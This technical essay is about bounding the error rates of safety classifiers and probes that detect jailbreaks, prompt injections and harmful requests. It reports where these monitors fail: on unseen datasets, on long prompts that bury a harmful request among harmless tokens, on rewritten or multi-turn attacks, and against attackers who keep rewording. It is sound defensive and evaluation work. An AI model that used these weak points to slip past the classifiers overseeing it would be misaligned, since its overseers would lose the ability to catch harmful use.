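A developer can use both samples well without knowing ρ. Up to constants, using only the more informative sample gives the best rate, and Hanneke and Kpotufe reach it by minimising the target error among classifiers whose source error is low. For a shortlist, this means discarding the candidates that are clearly worse on red-team data and choosing among the rest with labelled traffic. A numerical guarantee, however, requires values for ρ and C, and the condition covers every classifier in the family, so a developer can't verify it by testing a few. The exponent may also differ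 between families. *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* (2023) constructs two families that swap exponents from one pair of populations to another. A value that is plausible for linear probes is therefore weak evidence about the value for a larger network.

### Attacks the sample could not contain

Suppose 20% of deployment attacks use a technique that could not have appeared in the red-team sample. Suppose also that two classifiers agree on every prompt the sample could contain, but the first always catches the new technique and the second never does. They make the same errors on any red-team sample, however large, so no selection rule based on that sample can distinguish them. If both miss 5% of the other attacks, the first misses 4% of all deployment attacks and the second misses 24%.

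None of the bounds solves this problem. Computing the importance weight for the new technique would require dividing by zero. On attacks alone, the two classifiers always agree on S but disagree on 20% of T, so d in Ben-David's bound is at least 0.20. The resulting upper bound on the miss rate is at least 25%, which is correct but doesn't help in choosing between the classifiers. If the better classifier is the best in the family on both populations, the other has zero excess risk on S but positive excess risk on T, so no transfer exponent exists.

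A finite exponent is possible only if the family excludes such pairs. Hanneke and Kpotufe give an example with linear classifiers through the origin, where the source inputs lie on a small sphere and the target inputs on a larger one. No input belongs to both populations, yet ρ is 1, because a linear classifier gives the same label to every point along a ray from the origin. For a probe, the corresponding assumption is that new attacks produce activations in the same directions as old ones, and the red-team sample cannot confirm this.

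### Leaving out a whole dataset

A developer can at least imitate a shift by withholding an entire source of data. Fomin did this with 18 datasets and 105,000 prompts, covering jailbreaks, prompt injections, harmful requests and harmless text. Each linear probe trained on all the datasets but one and then classified the one left out (two related datasets counted as one, so there were 17 tests). Ordinary cross-validation also tests on new prompts, but from familiar datasets. The AUC fell for all four language models, including Llama-3.1-8B, the source of the figures mentioned earlier:

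| Language model | Cross-validation | Unseen datasets | Reported gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The rounded AUCs in the last row imply a gap of 16.9.)

Part of the explanation may be that six of the datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so a probe can predict a prompt's label by detecting which of these datasets it came from. A separate probe on Llama's activations identified the dataset correctly 89% of the time. But accuracy also fell on datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. On one that was half malicious, it fell from 94.5% on the official test set to 69.1% when the probe had never trained on that dataset. On another mixed dataset, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

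The average gap is a poor guide to any particular deployment. When trained on the other datasets, the Llama probe detected 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of instructions planted in the output of software tools, but only 43% of the plainly harmful requests in HarmBench. The probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none of the InjecAgent attacks. The 17 results are not independent, because their training sets overlap. Even if they were independent draws from a wider population of datasets, Hoeffding's inequality would show only that the true average accuracy is no more than 30 points below the observed 80.6%, at 95% confidence.

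False alarms are also a problem when harmful prompts occur at realistic rates. At a strict threshold, the Llama probe detected 59.5% of jailbreaks from unseen datasets and flagged 3.7% of benign prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were such a jailbreak, about one in 620 flagged prompts would be a jailbreak.

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the examples, balancing the classes and training the probe so that its features did not reveal the dataset. They changed the aggregate result by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst remedy removed the 16 directions in activation space that best predicted the dataset. It improved detection by 21 points on one set of attacks but reduced it by 34 on InjecAgent, which suggests that some of those directions also carry information about harm. Fomin did not tune the remedies exhaustively, so a better version of one of them might still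 work.

Holding out a dataset can understate the deployment gap if all the datasets were collected in similar ways, or overstate it if the held-out dataset is more unusual than real traffic. It also doesn't measure how well the classifier handles attackers who adapt to it.

### From short prompts to long ones

The probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini show how much one specific shift can matter. The short attacks in their data had fewer than 10,000 tokens. For the long ones, the team placed harmful requests before, after or within large amounts of program code, in prompts built to approach Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. These are the error rates on test data:

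| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Selected probe, using short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Probe from automated search | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

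The linear probe fails because it averages the scores of all tokens. A harmful request of 1,000 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 gets about 0.1% of the weight, so the surrounding code determines the result. An attention probe learns which tokens should count more, but small weights on roughly 900,000 harmless tokens can still add up to more than the weight on the request.

Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe, but at the 22-fold cost mentioned earlier. The last two probes in the table nearly matched it without any long training examples. The selected one computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so harmless text elsewhere can't lower an attack's score. Importance weighting could not have achieved this, because the training sample contained no long prompts to weight. The design relies on the assumption that harmful text looks the same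 within a window whether the prompt is long or short.

Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each of 900,000 positions independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, 59% of harmless prompts that long would trigger one. One of the team's probes, which used only the highest-scoring tokens, missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of long ordinary prompts.

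Success on one shift did not carry over to others. The attention probe trained on long prompts still missed 29% of attacks spread over several turns and 36% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. The long attacks are also artificial, so the 1.3% may not hold for long attacks that people write.

### New interfaces and new policies

The same harmful intent can reach a classifier in different forms. Someone trying to leak private data might ask for it directly, or the leak might appear only in the log of an AI agent's actions. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found that classifiers built for one interface often fail on another. Some of their tests also supply a new policy with each input, so the correct label depends on rules the classifier has not seen.

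Ben-David and colleagues give another bound that applies to a change of policy, with a separate term for the difference between the two labelling rules. If a new policy changes the label on 3% of traffic, a classifier that was perfect under the old policy is wrong on that 3%. Training on more data with the old labels only teaches the classifier the old rule more accurately. The remedies are to relabel the data under the new policy or to use a classifier that takes the policy as part of its input.

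Pham and colleagues had a language model rewrite each of 1,000 public examples in several forms, including conversations and agent logs. They then trained a 0.6-billion-parameter classifier to treat the different versions of an example alike. Its F1 score rose by 57 points on agent logs from an outside benchmark, and by 61 and 18 points on two benchmarks with new policies. The score hardly changed on standard prompts and responses.

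This result is better than any that Fomin's remedies achieved, but the tests differ. The training data already included agent logs, so the outside benchmark had a new source and format but not a new kind of input. The gains support adding expected forms of input to the training data, but do not show that the classifier will handle unexpected ones.

### An opponent who searches for errors

A shift bound treats deployment traffic as a fixed population. An opponent who keeps rewording a request until one version gets through is not sampling from any such population, and the average error rate is the wrong target. Let U(x) be the set of rewordings available for prompt x. The worst-case risk of f is

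R_U(f) = E[ max over z in U(X) of 1{ f(z) ≠ Y } ],

which counts a prompt as an error if even one of its rewordings fools the classifier. If each of ten rewordings of an attack has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the worst-case miss rate is 65%.

This changes little in the statistical analysis of the shortlist, because the new loss is still 0 or 1. With 10,000 independent prompts, the excess worst-case risk is at most 0.041, provided the developer can check every rewording in U(x).

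Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, construct an infinite family with a VC dimension of 1 whose worst-case losses can form every possible pattern. The construction starts with m harmful prompts, each with a separate set of rewordings. For each subset of the prompts, it includes a classifier that misses exactly one rewording of each prompt in the subset. No two classifiers miss the same rewording, so the family cannot shatter even two inputs. But the worst-case loss on a prompt depends only on whether some rewording of it gets through, and each combination of failures occurs for some classifier.

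Choosing the classifier with the lowest worst-case error on the sample can therefore fail. Montasser and colleagues construct a family of classifiers with VC dimension 1 that no rule is guaranteed to learn, however large the sample, if the rule must return a member of the family. This holds even when some member has no worst-case errors. They also prove that every family with finite VC dimension is learnable in this sense by a rule that may return a classifier from outside the family. For example, a vote among several linear probes need not be a linear probe.

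An earlier method sometimes needs a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension d, and 2^d is about 2 × 10^15 when d is 51. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) reduces this to a number linear in d by bagging, which combines classifiers trained on different resamples of the data.

The problem is easier for linear probes if the opponent can only move the activations a limited distance. With weights of length 1, a move of length 0.1 changes the score by at most 0.1. If inputs also have length at most 1 and all 10,000 training prompts are on the correct side by at least 0.2, the earlier margin bound limits the worst-case error to 24% at 95% confidence. But a rewording can move the activations much further than 0.1, and nobody has a complete list of the rewordings that keep a request's meaning. Kramár and colleagues say their probes do not significantly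 reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

### Certificates over regions of activation space

Another approach is to prove that a classifier flags everything in a region of activation space, with no reference to how often inputs fall there. *Beyond Red-Teaming* does this for the last step of a classifier, which computes a weighted sum w·x + b of the final activations and flags the text if the result is high enough. The method encloses the activations of known harmful texts in a box, after rotating the axes to fit them closely. The lowest score in the box is

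Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b,

where lᵢ and uᵢ are the lower and upper limits of the box on axis i. If this is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. The calculation is exact and takes one pass through the weights.

The team trained classifiers from three language models, BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and built boxes from 10,000 toxic texts. No classifier passed, whether the team used one box or several smaller ones. The classifiers scored some of the texts below the threshold, which ordinary testing would also have found, and a box that contains a misclassified text can never pass.

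A weaker certificate replaces the boxes with a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions fitted to the activations, and computes how much of the mixture lies above the threshold. The figures below are for the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error on 200 test texts, and the last column uses the 100 harmful ones among them:

| Classifier | Share of the fitted mixture flagged | Harmful test texts flagged |
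|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 100% |
| BERT | 55% | 86% |

The probability is exact for the fitted mixture, but real activations may not follow that mixture. GPT-2 detected fewer of the test texts than the mixture implies, so the detection rate can fall below the certified share.

Even if a box passed, the result would apply to a prompt only once someone had shown that the prompt's activations fall inside the box. The method does not analyse any of the earlier layers, which turn text into activations, so it cannot show that a reworded harmful request stays in the region. For Llama, a single box contained only 23% of held-out harmful texts. Conversely, a low-scoring point in a box may not correspond to any text, and the method cannot convert such points back into prompts. Kinds of harm missing from the 10,000 texts have no region, so neither these certificates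 nor the statistical bounds cover a new kind of attack.

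## A full selection worked through, and how to check a claimed guarantee

A developer usually meets related prompts, wrong labels and a long shortlist all at once. Suppose the running example has 100 finished candidates, an intraclass correlation of 0.1 within its 200 groups, and labels that each flip with probability 15% whatever the prompt. At 95% confidence, with all constants included, these are the bounds on excess risk under 0–1 loss:

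| What the bound allows for | Calculation | Excess risk at most | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: independent prompts, correct labels | 2√(ln 4,000 / 20,000) | 0.041 | Theorem |
| A correlation of 0.1 within groups | 0.041 × √5.9 | 0.099 | Approximation |
| The same, with 15% flips | 0.099 / 0.7 | 0.141 | Approximation, for flips unrelated to the candidates' errors |
| Any dependence within groups | 2√(ln 4,000 / 400) | 0.288 | Theorem |
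| The same, with 15% flips | 0.288 / 0.7 | 0.41 | Theorem, for flips unrelated to the candidates' errors |

Multiplying by √5.9 is the effective-sample-size heuristic, which no theorem supports. The 0.288 figure comes instead from treating each group as one observation, which requires the groups to be independent. They would not be independent if one tester wrote several of them.

Dividing by 0.7 is valid if the flip rate is at most 15%. At 20%, the divisor is 0.6, and 0.288 becomes 0.48. If the wrong labels may coincide with the candidates' errors in any way, the developer has to add 2 × 0.15 to 0.288 instead of dividing, which gives 0.59.

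The correlation of 0.1 must describe the recorded losses, because the developer averages those. If 0.1 is the correlation under correct labels and the label flips are independent, the flips reduce it to about 0.015 for a classifier with a 5% error rate. The approximate bound is then 0.077 instead of 0.141.

After seeing the results, the developer can tighten the 0.41 bound on excess risk. Suppose the chosen classifier disagrees with 1,850 of the 10,000 recorded labels, or 18.5%. With groups as the unit and a one-sided bound for all 100 candidates, its expected disagreement rate is at most 32.3%. Under random flips, its true error rate is also at most 32.3%. Excess risk can't exceed the error rate, so it is at most 0.323.

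Correcting the 32.3% for 15% noise would lower it to 24.7%, but that correction is less safe than dividing by 0.7. Overestimating the flip rate makes the corrected limit on the error rate too low, but it makes the limit on excess risk more cautious.

### Why no further factor covers deployment

All of these figures concern prompts like those in the sample. No factor for deployment holds for every classifier and every change in traffic. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested the guardrail model Llama Guard 3 8B on two sets of violations. The model missed 15% of a curated set and 46% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of malicious instructions planted where an AI agent will read them. It blocked 9% and 10% of the harmless cases, so the false-alarm rate did not reveal the difference in missed violations.

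The ranking of candidates can change too. Kramár and colleagues found that the best seed on their shifted test data was often much better than the one they had chosen.

The developer can instead state the assumption that the correct labels stay the same and that no kind of prompt is more than M times as common in traffic as in the sampled population. The error rate in traffic is then at most M times the error rate in that population. With M = 3, a limit of 12% becomes 36%. If traffic includes a new attack technique that is absent from the sampled population, M is infinite and the assumption gives no limit. The alternative is to label a fresh random sample of traffic.

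### How many groups a useful bound needs

To prove an excess risk of at most 0.05 under this noise, the developer must bring the bound on recorded labels down to 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035. Solving 2√(ln 4,000 / (2G)) = 0.035 for the number of groups gives

G = 2 ln 4,000 / 0.035² ≈ 13,500,

about 68 times as many as the developer has. The proof needs only one prompt from each group, so 13,500 unrelated prompts would do as well as 677,000 prompts in groups of 50.

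Shortening the list of candidates helps a little, but using a bound based on variance helps much more. The earlier Bernstein bound for a shortlist also applies to recorded labels if we replace n with the number of groups, G, and v with s². Here s² is an upper bound on the variance of a group's average difference in loss between any candidate and the best one.

If every candidate disagrees with the best one on at most 10% of prompts, s² is at most 0.1, however strongly the prompts in a group depend on one another. If the differences also have an intraclass correlation of at most 0.1, s² is at most 0.0118.

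| Bound | Groups needed |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding, 100 candidates | 13,500 |
| Hoeffding, 10 candidates | 9,800 |
| Hoeffding, 2 candidates | 7,200 |
| Bernstein, 100 candidates, at most 10% disagreement | 1,500 |
| The same, with a correlation of at most 0.1 | 380 |
| Empirical Bernstein, 100 candidates, observed variance 0.0118 | 2,500 |

The two Bernstein rows depend on limits that the developer has to justify. The last row replaces those limits with variances computed from the sample, and it covers every pair of candidates because nobody knows which candidate is best. It is the most defensible choice for a developer who can recruit a few thousand independent testers or users.

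A valid test can still fail a good classifier. *Available Guardrails* (2026) distinguishes a certificate's validity from its availability, meaning whether the data are sufficient for any policy to pass, and uses exact binomial calculations to plan for both. Suppose the requirement is at most 1% false alarms and a classifier's true rate is 0.5%. In the earlier test on 3,000 independent benign prompts, a single threshold fixed in advance passes if it produces at most 20 false alarms, which happens about 92% of the time for this classifier. With a Bonferroni correction for 100 thresholds, the limit drops to 13 false alarms, and the chance that this threshold passes falls to about 36%. The developer should calculate this probability before paying for labels.

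### What to buy next

Suppose an ordinary label costs $0.10 and an expert label costs $1, the illustrative prices in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024). The developer's $1,000 budget buys 10,000 ordinary labels or 1,000 expert labels. The table excludes the cost of writing prompts and treats expert labels as correct. It also keeps the correlation within groups at 0.1, although cleaner labels would usually raise it.

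| Purchase | Approximate bound | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.141 | 0.41 |
| 50 more prompts in each existing group | 0.136 | 0.41 |
| 200 new groups of 50 | 0.100 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 new groups of 10 | 0.081 | 0.23 |
| Expert labels for 5 prompts in each existing group | 0.152 | 0.29 |
| Expert labels for 1,000 random traffic prompts | 0.129, on traffic | 0.129, on traffic |

Adding more prompts from the same groups barely improves the bounds here. Adding new groups improves both bounds, and small groups improve them most. With expert labels, the approximate bound is slightly worse because that row uses only 1,000 prompts, but it no longer depends on assuming that mistakes in the labels are unrelated to the candidates' errors.

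The traffic audit is the only purchase that gives a bound for deployment. It assumes that the 1,000 prompts come from unrelated users. Because attacks are rare, it mainly measures false alarms. A developer worried about missed attacks should spend the money on new groups of attacks instead, though the result will depend on how well those attacks resemble real ones.

A labelling budget is often better spent on more prompts than on several annotators per prompt. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that, with a large enough budget, the best way to identify the better of two classifiers is to collect one label each for as many prompts as possible. Taking a majority vote of three labels per prompt increases the expected gap between the classifiers by a factor of at most 1.5, while tripling the number of prompts reduces the sampling error by a factor of 1.73. The theorem covers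 large budgets, but a numerical search over nearly five billion settings found no exception in small samples.

Dorner and Hardt list exceptions, such as noise that favours the worse classifier and a high cost of new data. The cost matters for red-teaming, where an attack may take longer to write than to label. With 15% flips and independent prompts, Hoeffding's inequality gives a tighter bound for the same budget with three labels per prompt than with one, once writing a prompt costs more than about 2.5 times as much as labelling it once.

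A developer who plans to train on the new data as well as select with it may need a different mix of cheap and expert labels than one who only selects with it. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* fine-tuned models on five binary classification tasks. Cheap labels alone gave the best accuracy with budgets up to $64. A mixture did best from $256 to just under $1,024, and expert labels alone did best above that.

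### A guarantee in writing

The cheapest improvement for this developer is to have experts label one random prompt from each group, at a cost of $200. These 200 labels are independent if the groups are, so the exact binomial limit applies. Suppose the classifier chosen with the ordinary labels makes 10 errors on them. Allowing for the choice among 100 candidates, its true error rate is at most 12.2%, compared with 32.3% from all 10,000 ordinary labels. The developer could then write:

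> With 95% confidence, classifier 17 is wrong on at most 12.2% of single-turn English prompts written by contractors recruited and briefed as ours were, with every contractor counting equally. A missed harmful prompt and a flagged harmless prompt each count as one error. Before sampling, we excluded prompts with images and prompts over 8,000 tokens. The unit of the calculation is the contractor. Our 200 contractors worked separately, each from a different template, and saw no output from any candidate. Experts labelled one random prompt from each contractor under version 3 of our policy, without seeing any classifier's decision. We treat their labels as correct, and classifier 17 made 10 errors on these prompts. We fixed 100 candidates and their thresholds before seeing any results on these prompts, and trained none of them on these contractors' work. We chose classifier 17 by its errors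 on 10,000 ordinary labels, and the limit allows for the choice among all 100. It does not cover deployment traffic or attackers who make repeated attempts. In a separate audit, classifier 17 made four errors on 1,000 random prompts from different users in the first week of June. With 95% confidence, its error rate on that week's eligible traffic was at most 0.92%. All four errors were false alarms and the sample contained no attacks, so the audit gives no useful limit on missed attacks. Both limits lapse after three months, or earlier if we change the classifier or the policy.

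The two limits each have 95% confidence, so the chance that both hold is at least 90%. The same arithmetic applies to Jawad and colleagues' guarantee for guardrail prompts, which limits missed attacks and ensures that the chosen prompt lets through nearly as much benign traffic as the best certified one. If each part has up to a 10% chance of failing, both hold with at least 80% probability. With 20 candidates and the 897 benign examples in one of their datasets, the guarantee places the chosen prompt's benign pass rate within 11.6 percentage points of the best certified prompt's.

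If the developer had kept improving candidates after seeing their results, accounting for the selection history would require a different calculation. Jawad and colleagues have a second procedure for this case, CRISP, in which a language model rewrites the guardrail prompt in response to earlier certificates. Like Thresholdout, CRISP limits how much information the search gets from the certification data, but it rounds its answers instead of adding noise. It found a certifiable prompt in all twelve prompt-injection settings, including the four where the fixed list of 20 had failed.

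CRISP was also repeated on 50 random splits of one dataset. In one run, with a cap of 20%, it certified nothing. In the other 49, the measured rate of missed attacks on test data stayed within the cap. Since every split came from the same pool of examples, these results support the calculation but can't show how the prompts would perform on other attacks.

The expiry date is a judgement, because no theorem establishes how long traffic stays the same. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) gives two reasons for having one: usage and attackers change, and a classifier's built-in policy may differ from the deployer's. The paper proposes a drift signal that needs no labels. A developer can use such a signal to decide when to repeat the audit, but the new limit still requires new labels.

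### Auditing someone else's claim

The same details let an outsider check a published guarantee. The table below is for claims about average error. For a certificate over a region of activation space, as in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, the reader must also check whether real prompts fall inside it.

| Question to ask | Evidence that answers it | Sign that the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Which population does the claim cover? | A sampling procedure that someone else could repeat | The claim names a benchmark but concludes something about users |
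| What does the number limit? | The loss, the weights and whether the limit is on risk or excess risk | Giving every input the same label would do as well |
| What counts as one observation? | Records of writers, templates, seed requests and conversations | Errors cluster by group, or one template appears in both training and test data |
| What had the testers seen? | A log of every attempt, including blocked ones | The developer kept only successful attacks |
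| Who supplied the labels? | An expert audit of a random sample | The audit changes the ranking, or the labelling model is related to a candidate |
| How many candidates did the developer try? | A log of every model, threshold and prompt scored on the data | Someone revised a candidate after seeing its score |
| Does the calculation give a proved number? | A theorem, its constants and inputs that reproduce the result | The claim gives only a rate, or puts an effective sample size into a theorem for independent data |
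| What did the developer leave out? | Counts and reasons, and the result if every exclusion were an error | The developer dropped difficult prompts after labelling them |
| Does it apply to deployment? | A dated random audit that states how many attacks it contained | The policy, model or traffic has changed since |

Lamb and colleagues' certificate for the larger Llama Guard on the Egida benchmark limits the error rate to 38.2%, using 792 examples. This limit is properly derived, since it comes from a theorem with explicit constants and the description length includes the choice of adaptor settings. Using the certificates to pick the best of the five guardrail models requires a correction for that choice, which raises the limit by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

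It takes more care to check which population the certificate covers. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) built Egida from 2,949 harmful requests, which they expanded with about 20 attack styles to 61,830 items. They labelled responses to 1,000 requests drawn at random from this pool. Random draws from a fixed pool are close enough to independent, so the certificate is sound for Egida itself. For a population with new attack styles, the sample size is the number of styles, and the 792 examples contain at most about 21 (counting requests with no attack added). A bound based on 21 observations would be vacuous for this adaptor. The test error doesn't measure performance on new styles either, because Lamb and colleagues split the examples at random, which puts the same styles in training and test data.

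The two papers describe the labels differently. Lamb and colleagues report a majority vote of five annotators, whereas Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues say that three of five authors judged each response, with an agreement rate of 75.48%. Assuming the three made mistakes independently and equally often, the majority would be wrong on about 2% of responses if 75.48% is how often all three agreed, or about 6% if it is the average agreement between pairs. Adding 6% to the certificate gives an upper limit of about 44% on the true error rate.

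Lamb and colleagues dropped 12 of the 1,000 examples for length, but counting every such case as an error would raise the limit by less than one percentage point. If one label is much more common than the other, a limit of 38% to 44% may still be no better than the error rate from giving every response the same label.
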